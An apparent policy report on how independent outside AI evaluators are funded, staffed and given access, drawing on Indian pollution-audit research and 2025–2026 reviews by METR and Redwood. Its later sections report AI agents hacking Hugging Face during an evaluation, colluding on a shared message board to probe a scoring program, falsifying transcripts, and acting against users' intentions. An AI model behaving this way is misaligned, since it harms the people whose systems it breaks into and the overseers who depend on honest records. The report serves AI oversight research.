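Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, while backchecks showed that 59% exceeded it. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. A plant that just passes attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

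The new rules cut these false reports by 80%, or 23 percentage points, but didn't eliminate them. Too many readings for smoke particles still fell just under the limit. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen them. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The effect is also partly due to a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values shrank it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

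The board's penalties explain why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was only slightly above it. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought a benefit of $7,300, but say these figures are far from definitive.

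The study could not measure the effect of each part of the package separately. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this incentive helped. The paper also argues that the parts depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with backchecks. And if nobody checks the work, auditors can pocket a higher fee without improving it.

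A second, concurrent experiment in Gujarat suggests that extra scrutiny alone achieves little. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same four researchers, describes how retired officials roughly doubled state inspections, from two to four a year per plant. The inspected plants received more citations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers explain that, after an inspection, a plant was still several steps away from a penalty.

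### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors already had licences, limits on their workload and compulsory rotation, but many still filed false readings while the plants chose and paid them. Licensing alone may not make AI auditors independent either. Fathom, a policy non-profit, has proposed a market of government-licensed verification organisations for AI. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Gujarat had government oversight on paper, so a licence would help more if the licensing body also rechecked a sample of the work and developers could not choose which licence holder evaluated them.

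Truthful reports also reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to punish the plant. An AI developer may be able to ignore an honest and damaging report no matter how the auditor is paid.

In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were available for several hundred plants, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen serious evaluators. Many of those evaluators are specialists, so a random draw could send a group that knows biology to investigate whether a model deceives its supervisors. Evaluators also need weeks to learn a developer's systems, while a pollution auditor spends about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in complex fields, where an auditor first has to learn the client's books.

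Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Smoke particles have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings. A model's tendency to deceive has no agreed unit. If two evaluators disagree, one of them may be dishonest, or they may have given the model different tasks. Paying evaluators for accuracy is therefore not yet possible in most areas.

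A second evaluator could do a narrower backcheck by rerunning a random fifth of the first evaluator's tests on the same saved copy of the model. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not badly designed tests.

The scale of fraud in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation either. A well-known research group has more to lose from a fabricated result than a firm selling certificates for $300. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation works better in a market with few auditors, but add that it has not been enough in recent American history without regulatory oversight. The pressure on an AI evaluator is more likely to affect judgments, such as which risks to examine and how firmly to word a conclusion. METR and Redwood admitted to something like this in their work on the Hugging Face attack, for which METR took no payment.

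### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR has gone furthest in avoiding financial ties to AI companies, refusing funding from both the companies and their executives. It worked under an unpaid agreement when it assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Philanthropists fund METR instead. In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, up from $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, CNBC reports. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

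Philanthropic donors can lose interest in funding evaluators, and they can have conflicts of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A ban on company money doesn't fully address his concern, because a donor who owns part of a developer could lose money over a damaging report. But such a donor has much less influence over the evaluator than a paying client does, especially if the evaluator has many other donors.

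AVERI, the auditing think tank, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) lists six donors of credits, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When someone asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation for the work. Credits are a smaller worry than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, but a group that needs thousands of test runs would still miss them.

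Even if a non-profit evaluator takes no fee, the developer still chooses whether to use it, so the non-profit can fear losing access to unreleased models. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would remove this fear.

### Evaluators that developers pay

OpenAI pays some of its outside assessors. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company and so a weak source, OpenAI pays them in money or subsidised computing power and never ties the payment to a favourable result. That would rule out the crudest form of bribery, but an assessor could still lose its next contract over an unfavourable result. Assessors that depend on OpenAI for a large share of their income have the most to lose.

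Anthropic also pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company plans to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, nearly three times the commitments METR had raised in half a year, though some of the money may fund work other than evaluating Anthropic.

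Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds, and the Accenture deal is not exclusive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The argument from urgency is reasonable because no common fund existed in September 2026, and waiting for one could have meant another year without outside evaluators inside the company.

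But Accenture already had another relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture was to train 30,000 consultants on Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

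On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, AI researchers published the open letter on evaluators' minimum conditions. They wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times, that evaluators should not be owned or governed by the frontier developers they evaluate and "should not have other significant commercial business with them". They also ruled out any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, since its business with Anthropic involves 30,000 trained consultants.

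The letter's concern has a precedent in Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions in consulting fees from it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse cost thousands of people their jobs and pensions. In 2002, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

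Accenture's position differs from Andersen's in some ways. Under its commercial partnership with Anthropic, it helps other businesses adopt Claude, and those businesses would want to know about a dangerous flaw. It also made a similar deal with OpenAI within days, so it could sell a rival's model if Claude developed serious problems. And it is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, whereas a small non-profit might need them. These differences weaken the conflict of interest but don't remove it. Anthropic could have avoided it by choosing a firm that doesn't sell Claude.

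### The offer to buy Goodfire

A developer can also try to buy an evaluator outright. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now helps OpenAI monitor training runs. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of a story in The Information, reports that in the summer of 2026 a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. OpenAI was investigating incidents that its models had caused at the time. Altman took part in the talks. The price would have been over four times the $1.25 billion valuation that Goodfire had announced in February.

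The two sides did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

A possible sale is a much stronger incentive than a fee. An owner who hopes for a better offer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the bidder, and no rule about payment for findings would cover that. In Goodfire's case the harm is limited, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who want to know what is wrong with their models. Mowshowitz suggests that readers draw conclusions about Goodfire's motives from its reason for refusing. That reason could make Goodfire more independent of OpenAI, since a company that wants several developers as customers has to avoid looking beholden to one of them.

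Anthropic, OpenAI's largest rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025 as part of the $50 million funding round described in SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). A stake that small gives Anthropic little influence, but Goodfire now sees inside OpenAI's training runs, and OpenAI might reasonably want to know what Goodfire's investors can learn.

### Other ways to pay and choose

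There are four main proposals for making evaluators less dependent on developers. They differ in who pays, and some let the developer choose the evaluator unless a further rule prevents it.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled levy | Developers, by a fixed formula | An independent fund | About $10–50 million from each leading developer, in one proposal | Developers can leave a voluntary fund |
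| Public funding | Taxpayers | A ministry or agency | Competitive salaries and computing power | Budgets and priorities change with the government |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer or a fund, at a set fee | A regulator, a fund or a random draw | Little to run, but evaluators lose time learning new systems | Too few qualified evaluators |
| Insurance | Developers, through their premiums | The insurer, or the developer with its approval | Part of the premium | Insurers can exclude the worst disasters |

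Koivula and Tlaie make the most detailed proposal for a levy. Leading developers would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which an independent non-profit would run with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate them after they had worked with the same company for a set period. At mid-2025 spending levels, the payments would have been similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit.

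That is probably too little for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's planned average of $200 million a year is four times the top of the range, and the proposal dates from before anyone had promised to put outsiders inside a developer for months. Raising the percentage is easy in principle, but keeping developers in the fund is harder if membership is voluntary, because the developer that fears the worst report gains most by leaving. Members would also share an interest in evaluators who don't cause trouble. A legal duty to contribute would solve the first problem, and giving outsiders a majority on the fund's board would help with the second.

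With public funding, developers don't pay the evaluators, who work for an employer that answers to voters. But a government can have a conflict of interest too. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and, according to CNBC, doesn't want to hold back an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. An agency that reports to such a government could lose its budget for a finding that frightens investors. Money also doesn't guarantee results, as the extra inspections in Gujarat showed.

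Having a third party assign the evaluator deals most directly with the problem in the invented example, because the developer can't punish the evaluator. This has rarely been tried. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor. With so few AI evaluators, a pure lottery makes little sense. A regulator or fund could instead pick a group qualified for the particular question and appoint it for three or four years, during which the developer could not dismiss it. The developer could object to a candidate on security grounds, but somebody else would rule on the objection. The appointing body would become powerful, though, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

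Insurers have a different reason to want honest evaluators, since they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An AI insurer could likewise offer a large discount to developers that pass a credible evaluation, and it would lose money if it accepted worthless evaluations.

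Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what a safe one looked like, and each explosion did limited damage. An AI catastrophe might have no precedent and could cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer that caps its payout at $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $2 billion or $200 billion, so its inspectors would concentrate on smaller, more common accidents. Developers also have little reason to buy much insurance unless courts can make them pay for the harm their models cause, so Koivula and Tlaie consider strong liability laws necessary for this remedy to work.

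## Hiring, and moving between developers and evaluators

Even an evaluator with secure funding has to find qualified staff. Judging whether a frontier model would deceive its overseers takes much the same knowledge as building one, including how training rewards shape behaviour and how to run thousands of tests on a large model. Most people with this knowledge work for developers or used to.

METR had only 35 employees in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. It still had fewer than 50 in October. By comparison, frontier developers may employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people in total, though many of them presumably don't do research. This range is based on a guess by Jasmine Wang, one of the fired researchers, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the 1,386 signatories of a petition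 to slow AI development made up 8–10% of frontier developers' staff.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, would like it to be several times larger and believes she could raise the funds, but says it is short of people. 金融界 reports that METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't fill its posts.

That is close to the cash salaries that developers advertise. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 for a head of preparedness, plus equity, which a non-profit can't offer. The Wall Street Journal estimated around then that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged around $1.5 million per employee. A researcher who chooses METR may therefore earn a similar salary but give up most of the total compensation a developer would provide.

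Government pay is lower. UK AISI adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. In 2025, its most senior advertised research posts paid about £145,000, more than half of it from the allowance. This is generous for the civil service but less than half of METR's highest figure.

Developers can also offer better tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at customer prices. The figure was at least $23,000 for each of the heaviest tenth of users. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, more than METR's top salary. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and evaluators get some free access, but few evaluators could give every employee a budget like that.

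AI agents might eventually ease the shortage by taking over some of an evaluator's work. OpenAI estimates that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But METR and Redwood found the agents' judgment much worse than a person's when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who uses a developer's model to examine that developer also has to trust the kind of system being examined.

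### How evaluators recruit

Evaluators partly make up for the shortage by training people who have never worked for a developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that between March and June the organisation hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another non-profit, and gave permanent jobs to some of its best infrastructure contractors. Contract work lets METR judge people on real tasks before hiring them permanently.

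People also enter the field through fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. MATS has supplied many of the field's staff, and some of its alumni helped found Apollo Research. Apollo has used a take-home test and interviews based on the job's tasks, which let candidates without a famous employer on their CV show what they can do.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation had three people in its new San Francisco office and aimed to have more than ten there by the end of the year. It sponsors visas and allows transfers between offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so the office should make it easier for staff to move between Apollo and the two developers.

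Placements inside developers give evaluators experience they can't get elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model to test the company's monitoring software. By mid-October, METR had six employees there. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

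Those six people are about an eighth of METR's staff. METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta. If each of the four companies took in a team of six all year round, METR would have to commit half its staff to them.

### Who moves, and what they take with them

Some evaluation organisations exist because someone left a developer. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* recounts that Barnes had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. Miles Brundage went from OpenAI to AVERI. Moves like these give organisations knowledge they would struggle to get otherwise, such as what a developer records and which teams to ask. The developer loses an internal critic, but OpenAI would probably have lost Brundage anyway, since he was already unhappy with its limits on publication.

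Moves between developers are harder to judge. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024 and continued the kind of research he had led at OpenAI, which closed his old team. He was part of a larger exodus. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left the company. The field may have lost little, because Leike could continue his work, but OpenAI went on training frontier models with fewer staff who might object.

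Dylan Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI, which hired him as head of preparedness in February 2026. He presumably knew how Anthropic assesses catastrophic risk, and hiring people with such knowledge can spread good practice between companies without a formal agreement. Less than six months later, OpenAI reorganised the work he had come to lead and he took on a different subject, which left little time for others to adopt any practices he brought.

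The clearest loss of staff is from evaluators to developers. Tomek Korbak worked at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni at Apollo when they led an influential 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Both then joined OpenAI. UK AISI and Apollo lost senior researchers but gained contacts at OpenAI who understood what an evaluator needs.

Demand from developers is also growing. According to OpenAI's own records, the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. New hires account for part of this, and the growth sped up after the Hugging Face attack. This is probably good for safety inside OpenAI, but such an incident gives the developer more reason to hire evaluators' staff just when outside evaluation becomes more urgent.

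Public examples mostly involve prominent people, so they can't show which effect is larger overall. Barnes's difficulty in hiring suggests that evaluators fare worse than developers in the exchange. A small organisation also suffers more from a single departure, because one person may be its only specialist in a subject.

### Shares, future jobs and friends

Someone who joins an evaluator after several years at a developer may still own shares in the developer. If those shares are worth $3 million and a damaging report would lower their price by 5%, writing the report would cost that person $150,000, even if the evaluator takes no money from the developer.

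OpenAI once had more direct leverage over former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman later said that in May 2024 the company had removed clauses that let it take back granted stock options and clauses that required employees to stay silent.

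The simplest rule is that an evaluator's staff must sell their shares in any developer they assess. Former Anthropic staff can do this more easily now that the company's shares trade publicly, though a lock-up period may delay them. Holders of unlisted shares usually have to wait for the company to arrange or permit a sale. In the meantime, an evaluator could keep a register of its staff's shareholdings and assign anyone with shares in the developer being assessed to other work. Including the relevant entries in each report would make the register more useful to readers.

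An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to avoid a quarrel with it now. Financial auditing deals with this through a cooling-off period. Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, a firm can't audit a company if the chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit as an employee of the firm within the past year.

A strict ban on moving to a developer could make it harder for evaluators to hire. A year is a long time in AI, and a young researcher may refuse a job at METR, which already has trouble hiring, if it rules out working for OpenAI or Anthropic for a year afterwards. A milder rule would require staff to declare job talks with a developer as soon as they begin and to stop working on any assessment of that developer. This rule would miss staff who hope to join a developer but haven't started talks.

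People who move from a developer to an evaluator need a cooling-off period because they could end up judging their own work. They also know best where to look, so an evaluator could let them advise colleagues on which records to request while somebody else draws the conclusions.

**Friendships.** The same few people deal with each other year after year. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo among the outside testers of its o3 model, and both were among its four partners in November 2026. Repeated contact builds trust, which makes developers more willing to share secrets, but it also makes a harsh report personally awkward. A register can record a marriage or a former boss, but it can't measure friendship, so teams drawn from more than one organisation are a better safeguard. METR and Redwood sent a joint team to OpenAI, which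 at least gave each organisation a colleague from the other who could question its judgment.

**Two developers at once.** Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* described the ban under discussion in October. If the ban applied to individuals, METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, and keep their files separate. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to give up one of the two developers.

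**Approval of individuals.** Mother Jones criticised OpenAI's power to approve members of an evaluator's team. This power is partly reasonable, because anyone who handles unreleased models needs a background check. But if a developer can reject anyone for any reason, it can exclude the person who asked the most awkward questions last time and still cite the evaluator's involvement. Former employees are especially likely to be excluded, because a company may distrust them for the same knowledge that makes them useful. The developer could instead be required to give a written security reason for each refusal, and the evaluator could publish the number of refusals.

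Whole organisations can also have a reason to please a developer. Reuters describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish, while those in the upper two don't, though their work is subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more rights after its current review. The prospect of more rights gives SecureBio a reason to please the company during that review, although Anthropic also has a fair reason to start cautiously with a new partner.

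Most of these safeguards are still proposals or are left to private contracts. The accreditation body that Brundage and colleagues want could make them common rules and punish evaluators that broke them. Until then, readers mostly depend on each evaluator to supervise its own staff.

### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and Wang had publicly supported the petition to slow AI development.

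The trouble seems to have begun with a leak about OpenAI's Astra model. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, which relays another publication's reporting, OpenAI spent part of September investigating it. The leaked information concerned "opaque recurrence", a feature that could make it harder to monitor how the model processes a request. OpenAI suspected the three researchers, who deny responsibility.

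OpenAI asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Its security officers reportedly found some chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that were set to delete messages after a certain time. The report doesn't identify the other people in those chats. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he said OpenAI gave its reason for firing him only verbally, citing how he had communicated with METR but not saying which communication it meant. He suspects the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He later said OpenAI had also told him that he used "unsanctioned channels"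 to contact a third party.

Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He thought the company was hinting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the three researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outsiders "could be next".

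OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders wrote on 9 October that they remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they did not consider the three's conduct to be one. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details.

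The two accounts are partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have sent METR something he had no permission to share, or used a channel that OpenAI didn't allow. Disappearing messages don't settle the matter, because they are a common security precaution but also remove the evidence that would clear or implicate someone in a leak investigation.

Several facts make it plausible that the stated reason was a pretext. All three had recently voiced alarm in public, and OpenAI has still not explained what the three did. The company has also faced this accusation before. In April 2024 it dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time. Aschenbrenner says he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

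But OpenAI had tolerated the three researchers' criticism until then. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad it let him say so. The company also told staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, including going ahead with embedded auditors. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but it signed an agreement with METR in November. Even Balesni said part of him hoped for a less sinister explanation, that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly.

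OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies", but in their letter they ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI should be able to settle this point fairly easily by publishing the policy that was in force in September, without discussing anybody's conduct. If the policy was vague, the company dismissed people for misjudging a limit it had not made clear.

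The effect on remaining employees matters more for outside evaluation. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from a party to the dispute, and current employees have said little in public. Their silence could mean that they are afraid or that they think OpenAI was right. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI can't repair the damage by stating its support for open discussion, because it would do so regardless. Employees would need to see colleagues criticise the company or help an auditor without harming their careers.

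### Who may speak to an evaluator

Embedded evaluators need help from employees because they can request only the records they know about. An employee can tell them that a log exists, that a team stopped using a safety test, or that a chart leaves out the worst runs.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

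The law, as passed in 2025, does not list private evaluators among those recipients. It would probably not protect an employee who gave METR an internal document, though it might protect one who sent the same document to the attorney general. The threshold is also high, because a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Korbak's concern, a gradual loss of the ability to monitor models, might not qualify.

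Employees therefore depend on company policy for most conversations with evaluators. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. OpenAI's terms a month later did not go that far, since they required interviewees to be approved. Developers have some reason to fear that private interviews could lead to leaks, especially if the evaluator also works for a rival. But embedded evaluators already handle confidential material under contract, and the same contract could cover what they hear in an interview.

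A better arrangement would let any employee speak privately to an embedded evaluator about its assessment, and would bar the developer from punishing them for sharing information that stays within that process. The developer could still discipline anyone who sent secrets elsewhere. Without such a rule, an engineer with doubts about a test has to guess whether they could be fired for discussing them with METR.

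## What outside reviews have found and what developers did about it

METR has produced most of the detailed public reviews of what goes on inside frontier developers. Such a review can reveal new facts, lead the developer to fix something, or delay or change a release. The public can read the new facts directly, but it usually learns of a fix only from the developer, and developers rarely explain in full why they delayed a model.

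Five reviews from 2025 and 2026 are public in enough detail to compare.

| Subject | Who, and for how long | Material | What they could not check | Known change by the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's sabotage risk report (2025) | METR, through written questions and interviews | The full report, including text that Anthropic planned to withhold | Many statements that METR had to take on trust | Anthropic noticed an internal misunderstanding about training |
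| Agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (February to March 2026) | METR, over four weeks | Each company's best internal models and private information about their use | Whether the companies had left anything out | None known |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents (July to August 2026) | One METR and one Redwood researcher, over three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Whether OpenAI's later fixes work | OpenAI says it patched the flaws in its production safeguards |
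| The Hugging Face attack (July to August 2026) | Two METR researchers and one from Redwood, six days on site | More than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts | Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies | OpenAI drew on the findings for its own report |
| The pace of Anthropic's research (August to October 2026) | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, over eleven weeks | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and about 15 interviews | How far benchmark gains carry over to work that is hard to grade | Anthropic promised its own analysis and new safety steps |

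### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that a model deliberately undermines the work of the people using it. METR agreed in October, but it reviewed Anthropic's argument without building a case of its own. A reviewer in that position can easily miss a risk that the developer did not think to write about.

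METR asked Anthropic for certain assurances about the models the report covered, then questioned employees in writing and in interviews. It also read the passages that Anthropic wanted to withhold and commented on whether the company had good reason to. For example, Anthropic told METR how much more computing power had gone into its newer models. The public had no way to check this figure, which mattered because the argument relied on each model being a modest step up from the last.

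One of METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic learned something from the review, though it doesn't show that the company changed its training. METR admitted that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

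METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's next argument. In its February 2026 risk report, the company claimed very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk could still have been low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

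The criticism came about three months after Anthropic's report, which is late to influence how a company uses a model. But Anthropic gave METR even deeper access that August, so the unfavourable review did not end METR's access. That was a mild test, because the review caused Anthropic some embarrassment but, as far as anyone knows, did not reduce its revenue.

### Four developers in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start operating outside human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their reasoning traces, and told METR how they used and monitored the models.

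METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small corrections and additions in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed the company's approval to publish.

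METR therefore controlled its conclusions but based them on evidence that the companies partly controlled. The companies could also withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information. Four companies completed the process, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and withdrew.

METR disclosed that, to stay on good terms with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell from the report which of the four monitors its agents worst, but avoiding comparisons may also be why the four rivals were willing to take part.

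METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR's report includes 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR drew these from the developers' public documents, private reports from the companies and its own tests. It relied on the companies' statements for some other points, such as whether a company had deliberately trained its models' reasoning to look readable.

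The report, published in May, warned that such operations would probably become much harder to stop within months, but no developer is known to have delayed a model or changed a safeguard because of it.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research (Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They worked at OpenAI on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August.

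The two extra visits made the findings more accurate. On the last one, when they also got the fuller set of transcripts, the researchers learned that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. A report based only on the first visit would have contained at least one basic misreading.

OpenAI set the seven questions for METR's investigation and the period it would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the official start date as 26 June, but adds that virtually all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own inquiry was out of scope. The team could therefore explain a lot about the agents, but could not judge the OpenAI staff who had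 seen suspicious activity in late June and let the evaluation continue.

The researchers left much of the reading to AI agents because each of the 1,300 transcripts was extremely long. The agents used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, without which the team could hardly have covered the records in six days. The team also found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so it was relying on AI systems to read some records that other AI systems had altered.

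Outside reviewers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their work operated. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI first said they were trying to steal the solutions to a test. If so, a company might only need to guard the solutions better, but if the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, similar behaviour could appear in any task that a program grades.

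OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report on the whole affair. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so the public has only OpenAI's account of much of what its staff knew and did.

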